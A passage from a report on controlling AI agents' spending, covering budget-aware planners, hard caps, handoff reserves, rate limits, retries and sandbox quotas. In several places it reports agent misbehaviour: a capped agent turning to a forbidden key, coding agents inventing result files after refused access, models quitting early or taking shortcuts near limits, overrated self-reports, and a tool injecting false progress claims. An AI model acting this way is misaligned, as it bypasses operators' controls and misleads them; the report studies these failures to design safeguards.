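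The 38-credit tool had worked on the first try in the run without a planner. One success doesn't prove the 35% estimate wrong, and even a tool certain to work would have left too few credits for the balance sheet. But the planner's refusals are reliable only if its classifier is accurate.

Liu and colleagues' main test used 765 tasks from StableToolBench, a collection of tool-use problems. Each task came with a budget of 50 credits and 20 tools with random prices between 5 and 50 credits. A task counted as solved only if the agent stayed within budget.

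| Method | Solved, GPT-4.1 mini | Solved, GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|
| No information about prices | 19.1% | 18.1% |
| Prices and running balance in the prompt | 30.9% | 48.5% |
| DFSDT: search several paths, drop any that go over budget | 44.9% | 57.2% |
| BTP: set a quota of calls for each tool in advance | 46.4% | 57.7% |
| BATS: change the agent's behaviour as the budget runs down | 53.0% | 52.8% |
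| INTENT | 63.8% | 76.0% |

The last four methods enforce the budget and never exceeded it. INTENT solves more tasks with the same money. When prices appeared only in the prompt, GPT-4.1 mini went over budget on about a third of tasks and GPT-5 nano on about an eighth, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding that models only weakly follow stated prices.

INTENT keeps much of its advantage without its more elaborate parts. When Liu and colleagues removed the look-ahead, so that the planner weighed only the next call's price against its chance of working, GPT-4.1 mini still solved 60.2% of tasks. When they kept the look-ahead but replaced the classifier with each tool's past success rate, it solved 62.7%. They didn't report a version with both simplifications, but an operator with a log of how often each tool works could probably get a good part of the benefit with a simpler planner.

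INTENT requires the price of every call before the agent makes it. It still worked well when the researchers raised or lowered the prices of important tools by up to half, because the price list was always current. It has no method for tools that charge by the length of the answer or by the minute. The budget covers only tool fees, not the tokens the planner uses. Agents with INTENT used 1.7 times as many tokens as agents without price information on GPT-4.1 mini, and 2.4 times as many on GPT-5 nano. The extra tokens are worth buying when one data request costs several dollars, but not when tokens are most of the bill.

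### Planning with only a meter

*Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs no price list. Its budget-aware value tree keeps several partial attempts at a question open at once, as branches of a tree. After each step, the model that runs the agent also scores how much the step added, from −4 to +4 on a ten-point scale. The method scores the change because models tend to overrate their own work when they judge it as a whole. If a step added nothing, the program tells the agent to try a different approach. If it helped, the agent continues along that branch, and it writes an answer once the score reaches 8 out of 10.

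The budget determines which branch the program picks next. Let r be the fraction of the budget left, taking whichever of searches and tokens is closer to running out. The chance of picking a branch with value V is proportional to

V^(1/r)

If two branches have values of 0.6 and 0.3, the program picks the better one about 67% of the time when the whole budget is left and the exponent is 1. With half the budget left, the exponent is 2 and the chance rises to 80%. With a quarter left, it is 94%. The agent therefore explores more at the start and increasingly favors the best branch as the budget runs out.

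The program also reserves tokens for a final answer. If the agent has no answer when the searches run out or only 20% of the tokens remain, the program makes it answer from the most promising branch. Avilla's research agent had no such rule and hit its cap before it had written anything.

Li and colleagues compared the tree with parallel sampling, in which the agent answers the same question repeatedly until the budget runs out, and the most common answer is used. They tested both on four sets of questions that require several searches. With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and a limit of 5 searches, the tree gave exactly the right answer 33.8% of the time on average, against 19.4% for sampling. Sampling reached 33.4% with 20 searches. With Qwen3-30B, sampling hardly improved with more searches, going from 28.9% at 5 to 29.3% at 20, while the tree reached 38.6% with 5.

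A further test with GPT-OSS-20B and 10 searches measured what each part contributed. Parallel sampling scored 26.8%. A tree that picked branches at random scored only 21.5%, because it spread a small budget over unproductive branches. Adding the critic raised the score to 30.9%, and adding the budget rule raised it to 38.8%. This is good evidence that reacting to the remaining budget helps, at least on short question-answering tasks.

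Li and colleagues also prove that, with a large enough budget, the tree will very probably reach an answer that its critic rates highly enough. The proof assumes that some path makes steady progress, and the required budget is impractically large. Even with only ten open branches, progress of one point per step and no sharpening of the exponent, their formula requires nearly 2,000 steps for a 95% guarantee, while the experiments allowed 5 to 20 searches.

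The method counts every successful search as one unit, so it needs only the number of searches left. It can't weigh a cheap, unreliable tool against an expensive, accurate one, and Li and colleagues leave unequal prices to future work. It also limits output tokens but not input tokens. The researchers estimate that searches make up over 90% of the cost, but this depends on using very cheap models. At Opus 5.5 prices, and with their assumption of ten input tokens for each output token, the smallest GPT-OSS budget would cost $0.12 in tokens and $0.05 in searches. Input tokens, which the method doesn't limit, would then be the largest part of the total.

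### Training agents to spend within a budget

INTENT and the value tree both leave the model unchanged and add components around it. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained the model itself. At every turn, the prompt included the agent's total and remaining budget in tokens, tool calls or steps, and the budget varied between tasks. They used the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 on AppWorld, where agents write code to carry out users' requests, and on a simple grid-world game.

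Even with this information, the untrained models struggled to succeed within the budget. Lamb and colleagues cite a similar result from BATS, where reporting the remaining budget helped large models use a bigger allowance when the researchers combined it with planning and checking.

Lamb and colleagues compared eleven training objectives, mainly to find out how training should penalize overspending. The simplest ends each practice run when the budget is gone, which loses useful lessons because a run that solves the task after overspending still shows how to solve it. Most of the others let the run continue and adjust the reward. One gives zero for any run over budget, even a successful one. Another gives −1, which teaches the agent that failing within budget is better than failing over it. A third kind subtracts more the further a run goes over budget.

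Some objectives use a separate learned penalty for each budget size. Otherwise, an agent could meet an average target by overspending on tight budgets and underspending on generous ones, which would not help a user who set a tight budget.

Training objectives that penalized overspending clearly beat both the untrained models and models trained only to succeed. The gains held for budget sizes the agents hadn't seen in training and for different kinds of AppWorld tasks. Agents trained with a limit on steps improved on a separate benchmark, ASTRA, without further training. A flat −1 penalty generally produced the agents that stayed within budget most often, while a smoothly rising penalty most often produced the highest success within a given budget. An operator with a hard cap would probably prefer the rising penalty, because the cap already prevents overruns and a very cautious agent may give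 up on work it could have finished.

### Whether the gap is closing

Agents are improving faster at adjusting their spending than at forecasting it. Lamb and colleagues' agents learned to adjust their spending to a stated budget and to the difficulty of the task, but the researchers did not ask them to predict costs. An agent can learn to finish quickly when its balance is low without being able to tell whether $3 will be enough. The evidence is also narrow, since the models were small and each combination of environment and resource needed its own training.

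Forecasting has improved less. Training fixed most of the errors on the yes-or-no question in Sokoban, but precise ranges remained poor and the skill didn't transfer well. One approach is to make the model reason about the remaining work before it gives a figure. *TokenCast* prompts the estimator to inspect the files, work out what the agent still has to establish, produce or check, and then estimate the remaining calls first and the tokens second. This may make the estimates less optimistic, but the estimator can't foresee a test that fails for an unexpected reason, so some uncertainty will remain however good the models get.

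BAGEN is still the best evidence on large commercial models, though it may be out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, and the researchers ran most of the five models they tested with little or no reasoning before each reply. But among the stronger models in BAGEN, skill at tasks was nearly unrelated to skill at estimating, so better models won't necessarily estimate better.

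For now, when an agent reports that it can't finish, it is worth at least pausing the run and asking a person, because the models tended to predict that they could. An agent's report that it is nearly done is much less reliable. An operator choosing a cap should rely on the recorded cost of past runs rather than on the agent's own estimate.

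## What happens when an agent reaches its cap

Some runs will reach even a carefully set cap before finishing. The response at that point determines what state the job is left in and how much of the money already spent is wasted.

### The possible responses

| Response | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|
| Refuse the next call | finished actions and a log, but no final answer |
| Cut the reply off | part of a sentence or tool call, which the operator still pays for |
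| Pause for approval | a run that can continue, and a half-done job until someone answers |
| Switch to a cheaper model | possibly a finished job, with the last part done by a weaker model |
| Slow down in stages | a working agent, and more time for a person to step in |
| Release a reserved allowance | a summary of what is done and what isn't, and less money for the work itself |

The simplest response is to refuse the next call. According to *How the agent loop works*, a run in Anthropic's kit for building agents that hits its dollar limit ends with an error code, the cost so far and a session identifier, but no result text. Any background agents it started also stop. The operator can resume the session with its full history, but a program that looks only for the result will find nothing.

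An agent can also reach its cap in the middle of a reply. *Budget Boundary Effects in Test-Time Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) examines this for programs that make repeated attempts at a maths problem. A strict program stops the model at the cap, while a looser one checks the budget only between attempts and lets the current one finish. The same nominal budget therefore leads to different costs and different usable answers. Cutting the reply off controls the cost more tightly, but an incomplete tool call can't run, and an incomplete solution may contain no answer.

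A system can pause an agent at its cap and let a person decide what happens next, as Anthropic's session budgets do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes a similar design for permissions, in which extra access uses up a budget that refills over time. If the agent requests access that it is allowed to have but that exceeds its remaining budget, the request goes to its owner, who can approve a top-up that the system logs.

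Switching to a cheaper model saves less than the difference in list prices, because one model can't use another's cache. Rereading Claude Code's median context of 123,000 tokens costs about $0.025 on Opus 5.5 when the text is in the cache. On a model at a fifth of the price, the first call would cost about $0.10 for the same text. If later calls get the same cache discount, it takes four more to recover the extra cost. The weaker model may also have to do the hardest part of the job.

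Slowing an agent down works best when its use is heavy but legitimate. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends allowing an agent fewer requests as its daily budget runs low, and cutting off individual runaway sessions. Suppose a team with a $100 daily budget spends $20 an hour, and its gateway halves the rate once $80 is gone. The last $20 then lasts two hours instead of one, which gives someone time to investigate. For the accounting agent in Mandiant's report, halving the rate would only have stretched the last $20 from about 1.5 seconds to 3.

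*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that software should predict when an agent will run out of budget and step in before then, so the agent can simplify its approach or ask for more money instead of failing abruptly. Agents forecast their own costs badly, so the harness would have to make that prediction, for example from the average cost per step so far.

### A migration that stops at record 60

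Suppose an agent with a $6 budget is moving 100 customer records from an old database to a new one. For each record, it corrects the formatting, writes the record to the new database and marks the old copy as moved. Each record costs about $0.10. The money runs out during record 61, after the agent has written it to the new database but before it has marked the old copy.

If the harness refuses the next model call, the run ends without a final message from the agent. If the operator then restarts the job as a new run, it may create 60 duplicates, spend another $6 and stop at the same point. Resuming the old session with a higher cap avoids this, but the operator has to know the session exists.

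If the harness pauses the run, the agent keeps its history. The operator approves another $4, and the agent marks record 61 and does the rest. But if the pause starts at 7 p.m. and the operator answers at 8 a.m., the company's customers are split between two databases for 13 hours. Any program that reads only one database will miss some customers.

Suppose the cap is $6.30 and the harness reserves $0.30 of it for a handoff note. Once the agent has spent $6, the harness tells it to make no more changes and write the note. In it, the agent could report that record 61 is half done and that it left the phone field blank in records 12 and 47 because they had no number. A log would show which records moved, but the reasons for such choices may exist only in the conversation.

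*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) argues for this kind of reserve because stopping an agent with only a budget-exceeded error discards work the operator has paid for. The reserve comes out of the declared ceiling instead of adding an extra turn, so the run stays within its limit. The paper allows no reserve when someone uses a kill switch outside the harness, which is sensible, because that person may no longer trust the agent to do anything.

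Any of these responses would disrupt the migration less if the harness itself kept a list of finished records. A new run could then start at record 61, and the operator could check the agent's note against the list.

### How agents behave near a limit

An agent can start working differently before it reaches a limit. Cognition saw this when it moved its coding agent, Devin, to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5*, 2025). As the model neared what it took to be the end of its context window, it began to summarise its progress and close out tasks. It took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete even with plenty of room left. It consistently underestimated its remaining tokens, giving precise but wrong figures. Sometimes it spent more tokens on summaries than on the problem.

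Cognition called the behaviour "context anxiety". A reminder at the start of the prompt wasn't enough to prevent it, so the company added another at the end. It also switched on a context window of 1 million tokens but capped actual use at 200,000, a limit hidden from the model. The model then worked normally, because it appeared to have plenty of room.

This is one company's account of one model, with no published figures for the behaviour. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, measured something similar with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 12 disks take at least 4,095. They gave the puzzle to six models, none newer than 2025, and used a panel of models to flag answers that claimed the task was too long to complete. Every problem fitted within the models' limits.

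Flagged answers were about 15 percentage points less accurate than others, after controlling for the model and the number of disks. Correct answers were 54% longer when the model had voiced this worry. When the researchers asked each model afterwards how many tokens its answer had taken, it overestimated by about 24% if it had voiced the worry and underestimated by 19% if it hadn't. The underestimate fits the optimism that Lin and colleagues found in agents' forecasts.

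The accuracy result doesn't prove that the worry caused the failures, because a model may be more likely to voice doubts when an attempt is already going badly. The method also misses cases where a model takes a shortcut without saying so. This may be why only 11% of failures by Sonnet 4.5, the model in Cognition's account, involved an explicit claim of too little room, compared with 73% for the older Sonnet 3.7.

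Training can reduce the habit. Igbinedion and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on correct answers that contained no such worries. On seven-disk puzzles, which weren't in the training data, the share of flagged answers fell from 63% to 34%. Anthropic reports a similar improvement between two of its models. With Sonnet 4.5, compaction wasn't enough, so the harness had to clear the context and hand the work to a fresh agent. Opus 4.5 largely lost the habit, and the engineer dropped the resets.

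Newer models still respond to limits in different ways. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, a report from NVIDIA, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) let four 2026 models decide when to compact their own history. The models answered 90 questions about US government finances by searching a large set of documents, and the harness warned them when their context was nearly full. With a 64,000-token limit, Claude Opus 5.5 usually answered at the first warning. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro usually compacted their history and carried on.

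At small limits, Opus scored lower than when the harness handled compaction. Answering early probably cost it some correct answers, though the researchers didn't test that separately. GPT-6.1 Sol gained most from managing its own history, and its score at 32,000 tokens rose from 21% to 56%.

The models' instructions were to consider compacting only once the context was 85% full. Without that line, Kimi's median first compaction moved from 84% to 29% of a 128,000-token limit, and Opus started at 16%. At limits of 128,000 tokens and above, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower without the line than with harness-run compaction, while GPT and Opus showed no comparable change. Eight points is about seven questions, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The researchers suggest that training may be the cause, since Kimi K3's developers penalised overly long runs.

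All of this concerns context windows, and an agent may treat a budget of searches differently. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), the accuracy of the BATS method rose from 29.8% with a budget of 3 tool calls to 37.4% with 200. An ordinary agent never got above 30.7%, because it left most of the larger budgets unused. Although information about a budget can cause an agent to finish early, it can also prevent this, at least in combination with the planning and checking in BATS.

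An operator who shows an agent its remaining budget should give an accurate figure and state when to start winding down. In Devoto's experiment, one sentence with a threshold made most of the models wait.

### Extending a cap when the work is advancing

A fixed cap stops an agent that is nearly finished at the same point as one that is stuck. Zhang and colleagues tested a cap that grows when the agent makes progress. They ran 24 workflows, each with ten milestones, twice with Mistral Small 4, a small commercial model. In one run the cap stayed at $0.10, and in the other the harness raised it to $0.13 after seven milestones and to $0.16 after ten. The last increase worked much like an allowance for a summary, because an agent that had passed all ten milestones could still need money to give its answer.

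| | Fixed cap | Cap extended on progress |
|---|---|---|
| Workflows completed correctly | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Stopped by the cap before finishing | 9 | 0 |
| Failed because of a tool | 2 | 2 |
| Average cost per run | $0.099 | $0.113 |
| Total cost per correct result | $0.18 | $0.12 |

The extended cap cost 14% more per run but a third less per correct result, because the operator paid for fewer unfinished jobs.

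The experiment doesn't show that checking progress helped, because no runs had a fixed cap of $0.16 and the extra money alone might have done as well. The fixed cap of $0.10 was also very close to what the tasks cost. Agents with that cap succeeded 9 times in 12 when their run came second and could use the cache from the first, but only 4 times in 12 when it came first. The main advantage of checking progress should be that stuck agents still stop at $0.10, but the test had too few stuck agents to measure that. In a smaller test on another provider, agents with the extended cap finished 9 of 12 workflows, and the researchers calculated that they would have finished 7 with a fixed $0.10 cap.

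The harness verified progress itself by checking that the agent had reached the milestones in order and comparing the final answer with exact facts the researchers had fixed in advance. Progress reports from the model or a tool could not release money.

An agent's own report is a poor basis for extending its cap because agents tend to overrate their work. Anthropic found that agents confidently praised output that a person would consider mediocre, and that it was easier to tune a separate evaluator to be sceptical than to make an agent criticise itself. An agent in a retry loop would probably report every time that it was nearly done. A malicious tool could also return text claiming that the agent had reached a milestone, and the agent might repeat the claim.

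Most operators don't know the right answer in advance, but many jobs produce something a program can count. In the migration, the harness could release $1 for every ten records that match in both databases, up to a fixed total of $10. A research report has no such measure, so a person would have to approve the extension.

Some checks can be passed by deleting the thing to be checked. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 of these in their own published catalogue. If the migration's test were that no unmoved records remain in the old database, an agent could pass it by deleting them. Counting the matching records in the new database avoids this problem.

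### Whether to tell the agent why it was stopped

An agent can learn why a call was refused only if the model runs again. When the harness refuses a tool call, it can return an explanation as the tool's result. But if it refuses a model call, the model won't run again to read an explanation unless the operator has kept some budget in reserve.

The main reason to explain a refusal is that the agent may otherwise repeat the call. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which checks agents' tool calls against formal rules, compared bare refusals with refusals that gave the reason. Across five models, explanations cut blocked calls from 983 to 719. The share of refused actions that agents later carried out properly, for example after getting the user's confirmation, rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Overall task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

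Explaining an error can also lead an agent to stop, which is usually the purpose of a cap. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) tested error messages from tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. When a message gave only the cause of the error, and the cause was a missing permission or a rate limit, agents ended their turn without a repair in at least 89% of trials. The paper counts this as a failure to recover, but ending the turn is the right response when a budget has run out.

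Some models ignore even a clear explanation. In *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026), refusals named the missing fields, but one model still sent the same faulty call four times. The paper suggests that the failed call may prompt the model to repeat it because it remains in the context. When the agent in *CADFather* (2026), which reconstructs 3D designs, uses up a tool's budget, it gets an explanation and the tool disappears from its list of available actions.

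If an agent is told about its cap, it may treat the cap as an obstacle and look for another way to spend. Improvado's blocked agent turned to a forbidden key, but nobody had told it about a cap, so the case doesn't show that an explanation encourages this behavior. The experiments on refusals measured repeated calls and repairs, so they don't show how often a refused agent would try to spend money elsewhere.

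Trying another route is sometimes acceptable. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents remember users' preferences, includes two preferences about what an agent should do when it is blocked. One user wants it to try at least one alternative. Another wants it to stop, say what it didn't do and why, and explain what the user has to decide. An agent told only that a call failed has to guess which of these the operator wants.

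On balance, operators should tell the agent that it has reached its cap, because the evidence that this reduces wasted calls is better than the evidence that an explanation causes evasion. They should state that the limit is deliberate, tell the agent not to look for other ways to continue, and explain how to ask for more. They still need to close the other routes, since an agent could find an unprotected key without ever getting an explanation.

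Requests for more money need a limit too, or an agent could wear its owner down by asking repeatedly. The permissions system in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* raises the price of each new request by a factor of

1 + λ × (sum over earlier requests of 2^(−age/T))

where λ sets how steep the increase is and T is the time after which an earlier request counts half as much. With λ = 0.5, an agent that has just made three requests pays 2.5 times the normal price for a fourth, or 1.75 times if it waits for a period of T. Refused requests count as well, and agents share their parent's record, so an agent can't reset the price by starting another one. An agent that legitimately needs several small permissions in a row also pays more.

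## Rate limits, retries and backoff

A hard cap stops an agent until someone raises the cap or a new period begins. A rate limit usually stops it only for seconds or minutes, so the right response is to wait and try again. Agents and the software around them often get this wrong by retrying too soon, too often or not at all.

### How a service counts requests

A service that allows 60 requests a minute can count them in a fixed window, starting again from zero at the beginning of each clock minute. A client can then send 60 requests at 12:00:59 and 60 more at 12:01:00. The service accepts all 120 within about a second, twice its limit, because each batch falls in a different minute.

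A sliding window closes this gap by counting back from the present. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, accepts a request at time t if

N(t) < L

where N(t) is the number of requests accepted in the last W seconds and L is the limit. (The specification calls this a fixed window, but the period it counts moves with the clock.) The service has to store the time of every recent request.

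A token bucket stores only two numbers, a balance and the time of the last update. Its tokens are permits to make a request and have nothing to do with text, so they are called credits here. The bucket holds at most B credits and gains r credits a second. If it held b credits Δ seconds ago, it now holds

min(B, b + r × Δ)

The service accepts a request if the bucket contains at least one credit, and then removes one credit. Over any T seconds, it accepts at most B + r × T requests from a client, where B is the most credits the bucket can hold and r is the number of credits added per second.

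| Method, with a limit of 60 requests a minute | Most requests in any 60 seconds |
|---|---|
| Fixed window | 120, possibly all within a second |
| Sliding window | 60 |
| Token bucket, B = 60, one credit a second | 120, of which 60 can come at once |
| Token bucket, B = 10, one credit a second | 70, of which 10 can come at once |

Anthropic's rate limits behave like a token bucket, with capacity that refills continuously. A client that tries to use its whole minute's allowance in one burst may therefore succeed once and then have to slow down.

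### Waiting before another attempt

A service that refuses a request because of a rate limit normally answers with HTTP status code 429, "Too Many Requests". It can add a Retry-After header, a line in the reply that gives the time to wait. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) points out that clients don't have to comply.

When the server does not specify a wait time, the usual method is exponential backoff, in which the client doubles its wait after each failure. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents that run on small models, retries a failing tool call after waits of 1, 2 and 4 seconds, then gives up. If a hundred clients fail at the same moment, however, they will all retry together after one second and again two seconds later. Clients avoid this with jitter, which randomizes the waits, often by picking each one between zero and the doubled value.

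Backoff works less well when many clients share one limit, as a company's agents often do. Each client reacts only to its own failures and keeps running into a limit the others have used up. *Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting* (2025) emulated this situation and found that exponential backoff produced many 429 replies. Two algorithms that also took congestion into account cut these errors by 70% to 97%, but made the work take 12% to 28% longer.

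A program that all the agents' requests pass through can manage rate limits centrally. *HiveMind* (2026) describes one that reads the remaining allowance from the provider's replies and pauses agents before they reach the limit. The program slowly raises the number of simultaneous requests while replies are fast, and halves it after an error.

### How retries multiply

Suppose an agent's tool relies on a web service that is down. The HTTP library, the code that sends the tool's web requests, tries four times before it reports a failure. The agent framework counts that as one failed attempt and makes four of its own, so the service receives 16 requests before the model gets an error message. If the model then calls the tool four times, the total is

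4 × 4 × 4 = 64

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives the same figure, 64 attempts, for ordinary web software with three layers. All of them reach a database that may be failing because it is overloaded.

Stacked retries also make backoff less effective. If the library waits 1, 2 and 4 seconds between attempts, it starts again from one second whenever a layer above it retries. If the other layers add no delay, the 64 requests go out in about two minutes. A single layer that kept doubling its wait would send seven requests in that time.

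*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) proposes that no layer should retry a failure that another layer has already retried, but acknowledges that Joshi's own harness breaks this rule. One layer tries each request three times and the loop above it runs up to six rounds, for a total of up to 18 requests. A cap on the number of rounds and an overall deadline keep that total from growing.

### What the model adds

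An HTTP library retries a failed request unchanged, but an AI agent may respond to the error by rewording the request, using another tool or starting the task again. After a search for "Acme Q3 revenue" fails, it might search for "Acme third-quarter sales", then open Acme's website, then go back to searching. A harness that stops an agent after three identical calls would not stop this one, even though each search may hit the same rate limit.

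A harness can instead count failures by service and type of error, ignoring the wording of the request. Three rate-limit errors from the search service would then stop further searches, whatever the agent was looking for. Errors in the agent's own requests need a looser limit, because rewording the request may fix them.

The model can also keep calling a failing tool after the harness has stopped retrying. In *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), the harness retried rate-limit errors up to eight times, with growing random delays. The model rarely filled its context window, but when it did, it was usually because it kept calling the same failing tool. Retry loops are also the largest group in Khan's catalogue.

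### How agents respond in tests

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 test rate limits directly, and most of those use simulated services. Their results suggest that models often give up after temporary errors and keep retrying after permanent ones.

*MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* reports a test of five OpenAI models on 24 tasks interrupted by a rate limit. The agents completed 6% of the tasks when the error message ended with "Wait before retrying." and 88% when it named the call to repeat. When the message was just "Operation failed.", they completed 59%, because many tried again. The agents could only call tools and had no clock or way to pause, so stopping was a reasonable response to an instruction to wait. The simulated service accepted the repeated call at once, so the 88% result shows that the models follow a clear instruction, but not that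 they could handle a limit that lasts a minute.

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) found that five of six open models repeated a call in at most 37% of cases after a temporary failure, such as a dropped connection or a rate limit, although repeating it was the right response. By contrast, when a service permanently refused access in a small test with a coding agent, Qwen3-8B sent that service an average of 7.7 requests and Qwen3-32B sent 3.8. The agent also wrote a file of invented results in 33% of runs with Qwen3-8B and 50% with Qwen3-32B.

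The researchers then added a note after the error saying that retrying could not fix it. In all 12 runs with the note, the agent made one request, reported the problem and invented nothing. The change was large, though the exact percentages are not reliable because each model had only six tasks.

*ContractBench* (2026), which tests how agents handle the timing and exact content of tool results, lists scores for seven open models. Only Qwen3.5-397B scored above zero on the rate-limit task, with 0.67, and all seven scored zero on the retry and backoff task. Three of the seven also scored zero on every other task listed, so their zeros are weak evidence about rate limits in particular.

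Commercial search services don't wait as asked either. Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's search tools pages that returned an error and a Retry-After of ten seconds. OpenAI's tool retried too early after a 503 (service unavailable) and didn't retry after a 429. Anthropic's didn't retry after either error. xAI's sends several requests at once even when a page loads normally, so the researchers couldn't tell which were retries. The companies' fetching software made these requests, so the test measures that software's behaviour more than the models' judgement.

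An agent that gives up after a failed fetch sends the website fewer requests, but the customer still pays for the attempt. For all three companies, a failed fetch used about as many input tokens as a successful one.

### When a retry does the job twice

A 429 normally means the service did not carry out the request. After a timeout, the agent does not know whether the request went through, so retrying an order or a payment could create a second one.

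According to *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), a retry after a timeout is justified when there is proof that the original request ended without effect and can't take effect later, or when the service guarantees that a repeat will do nothing new. Services usually provide that guarantee through an idempotency key, an identifier that the client attaches to a request. If the service receives the same key again, it treats the request as a repeat.

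In one of the paper's experiments, the prompt displayed a useless key alongside the right one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the right key in 39 of 40 trials when the prompt labeled the useless key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose correctly every time. But in Limbo, a multi-turn test the paper cites, Sol duplicated work in 65% of cases where the original request took effect late, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 25%. None of the 432 retries that kept the original key produced a duplicate.

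If a service doesn't accept such keys, the harness can check whether the action has already happened before it allows a retry. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that this led to fewer repeated actions than retrying blindly. The check fails if it reads outdated information, or if the original request goes through just afterwards.

### Why a rate limit does not bound cost

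A rate limit bounds the number of calls in each period, but the periods keep coming. The most an agent can spend is

calls allowed per hour × price per call × hours until someone stops it

Many articles illustrate the risk of retries with a $1.6 million weekend. *The $1.6 Million Weekend* (SD Times, March 2026) describes a company whose service reviews contracts at $1.58 each. On a Friday evening, an agent's request times out and it begins to retry. By Monday morning it has processed each contract in a batch of a thousand a thousand times, and the bill comes to $1.6 million. The gateway approves every request because each is valid and within the rate limit.

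The SD Times story of a $1.6 million retry bill is probably an illustration. It names no company or source, and its total comes from round numbers. A thousand retries of one contract cost $1,580, and the author asks the reader to multiply that by a thousand contracts. apidays' *Community Spotlight*, an industry newsletter, calls the story "an example". Zuplo's *API Cost Protection*, a page by a company that sells API gateways, presents it as a real incident from early 2026, but its only support is the SD Times article. The figure shouldn't appear in a list of recorded losses.

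A million calls in the 62 hours from 6 p.m. on Friday to 8 a.m. on Monday come to about 270 a minute, so a limit of 300 a minute would have let them all through. The company would have to allow only 20 calls an hour to keep the weekend's bill under $2,000 with a rate limit alone. Reviewing each of the thousand contracts once would then take 50 hours, and an unnoticed loop could still cost about $22,750 in a 30-day month. A hard cap of $2,000 would let the agent review the whole batch at full speed for $1,580 and would stop the loop soon afterwards.

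Rate limits still help when someone is monitoring the agent, because they reduce how much it can spend between an alert and the response. At 20 calls an hour, a 12-hour delay in responding would cost at most $379.

### Who should own the retry

The harness should normally handle temporary failures, because it can wait without running the model. When the model handles them, each attempt requires another call that processes the conversation again, at the full input price if the cache has expired during the wait. The harness can also count attempts reliably, reuse the original idempotency key and warn other agents that a service is down.

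Joshi suggests having a single function in the harness decide whether to retry, wait, switch to a backup model or stop, based on the type of error, the attempts so far and the time elapsed. Joshi's harness never retries a failed login or a malformed request. If a provider asks for a wait of more than about a minute, the harness treats the limit as used up instead of retrying, because the status code alone may not show which kind of limit the agent has hit.

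The layers below then need to stop retrying, which usually means switching off the HTTP library's own retries. Google also recommends setting one deadline at the top and passing the remaining time down to each layer. If a request has 30 seconds and the first layer uses 7, the next layer gets 23.

A harness or gateway can also limit retries to a share of all traffic. Conference slides published by USENIX (2018) give 10% as an example. At that rate, a single agent that makes 40 calls could retry only about four times, so the limit better suits a gateway that handles thousands. The limit also misses the model's reworded attempts unless the gateway can recognise them as retries.

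One objection is that the harness often can't identify the type of failure. Woo and colleagues built software that classifies errors from their text. On one benchmark, it gave the right guidance for only 29.8% of the explicit errors, the wrong guidance for 3.9% and no guidance for 66.3%. A program given the exact type of each error did 17 to 19 percentage points better on the benchmark's tasks. A harness that runs the tool itself should have more information than software that only reads the error text, but some services return errors too vague for anyone to classify.

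Another objection is that the model may have better options than waiting, such as working on another part of the task, using a different source or correcting its request. This is a good reason to return control to the model when the wait is long or the request is wrong. The harness should then report when the service will be available again and refuse calls to it until then. Otherwise the model may start a new round of retries.

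Refusing those calls doesn't stop the agent from sending the same work to another paid service, so the harness also needs a limit on failed calls across the whole task. The limit should be high enough that the agent can try a reasonable alternative.

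## Compute and infrastructure quotas

Many agents can run code, and some hold credentials that let them rent machines. A limit on model calls doesn't cap the computing those calls start, since a command of a dozen tokens can launch a server that costs $44 an hour or a program that fills a disk. Operators limit this use in the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent's code runs, and in the cloud account, through which an agent can create machines outside the sandbox.

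### Limits on one sandbox

Qoder, a programming agent, gives each sandbox four virtual processors, 8 GB of memory and 25 GB of disk (about 18 GB of it usable), and limits each turn to 30 minutes. These limits guard against different failures. An infinite loop uses up processor time, a script that loads a whole dataset at once uses up memory, and a runaway log fills the disk. A command waiting for input that never comes uses almost no resources, so only the time limit stops it.

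On Linux, the kernel (the core of the operating system) can enforce many of these limits through control groups, which Heo (2015) describes in *Control Group v2*. A control group is a set of processes whose total resource use the kernel tracks. The operator puts the sandbox's first process in a group and writes the limits into that group's settings files. Each new process begins in the same group as the process that started it, so an agent can't get a fresh allowance by starting another program.

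| Resource | Setting | What the kernel does at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | cpu.max | makes processes wait for the next period |
| Memory, soft limit | memory.high | slows processes and tries to reclaim memory |
| Memory, hard limit | memory.max | kills a process if it can't reclaim enough |
| Number of processes | pids.max | refuses to start another |
| Disk speed | io.max | delays reads and writes |

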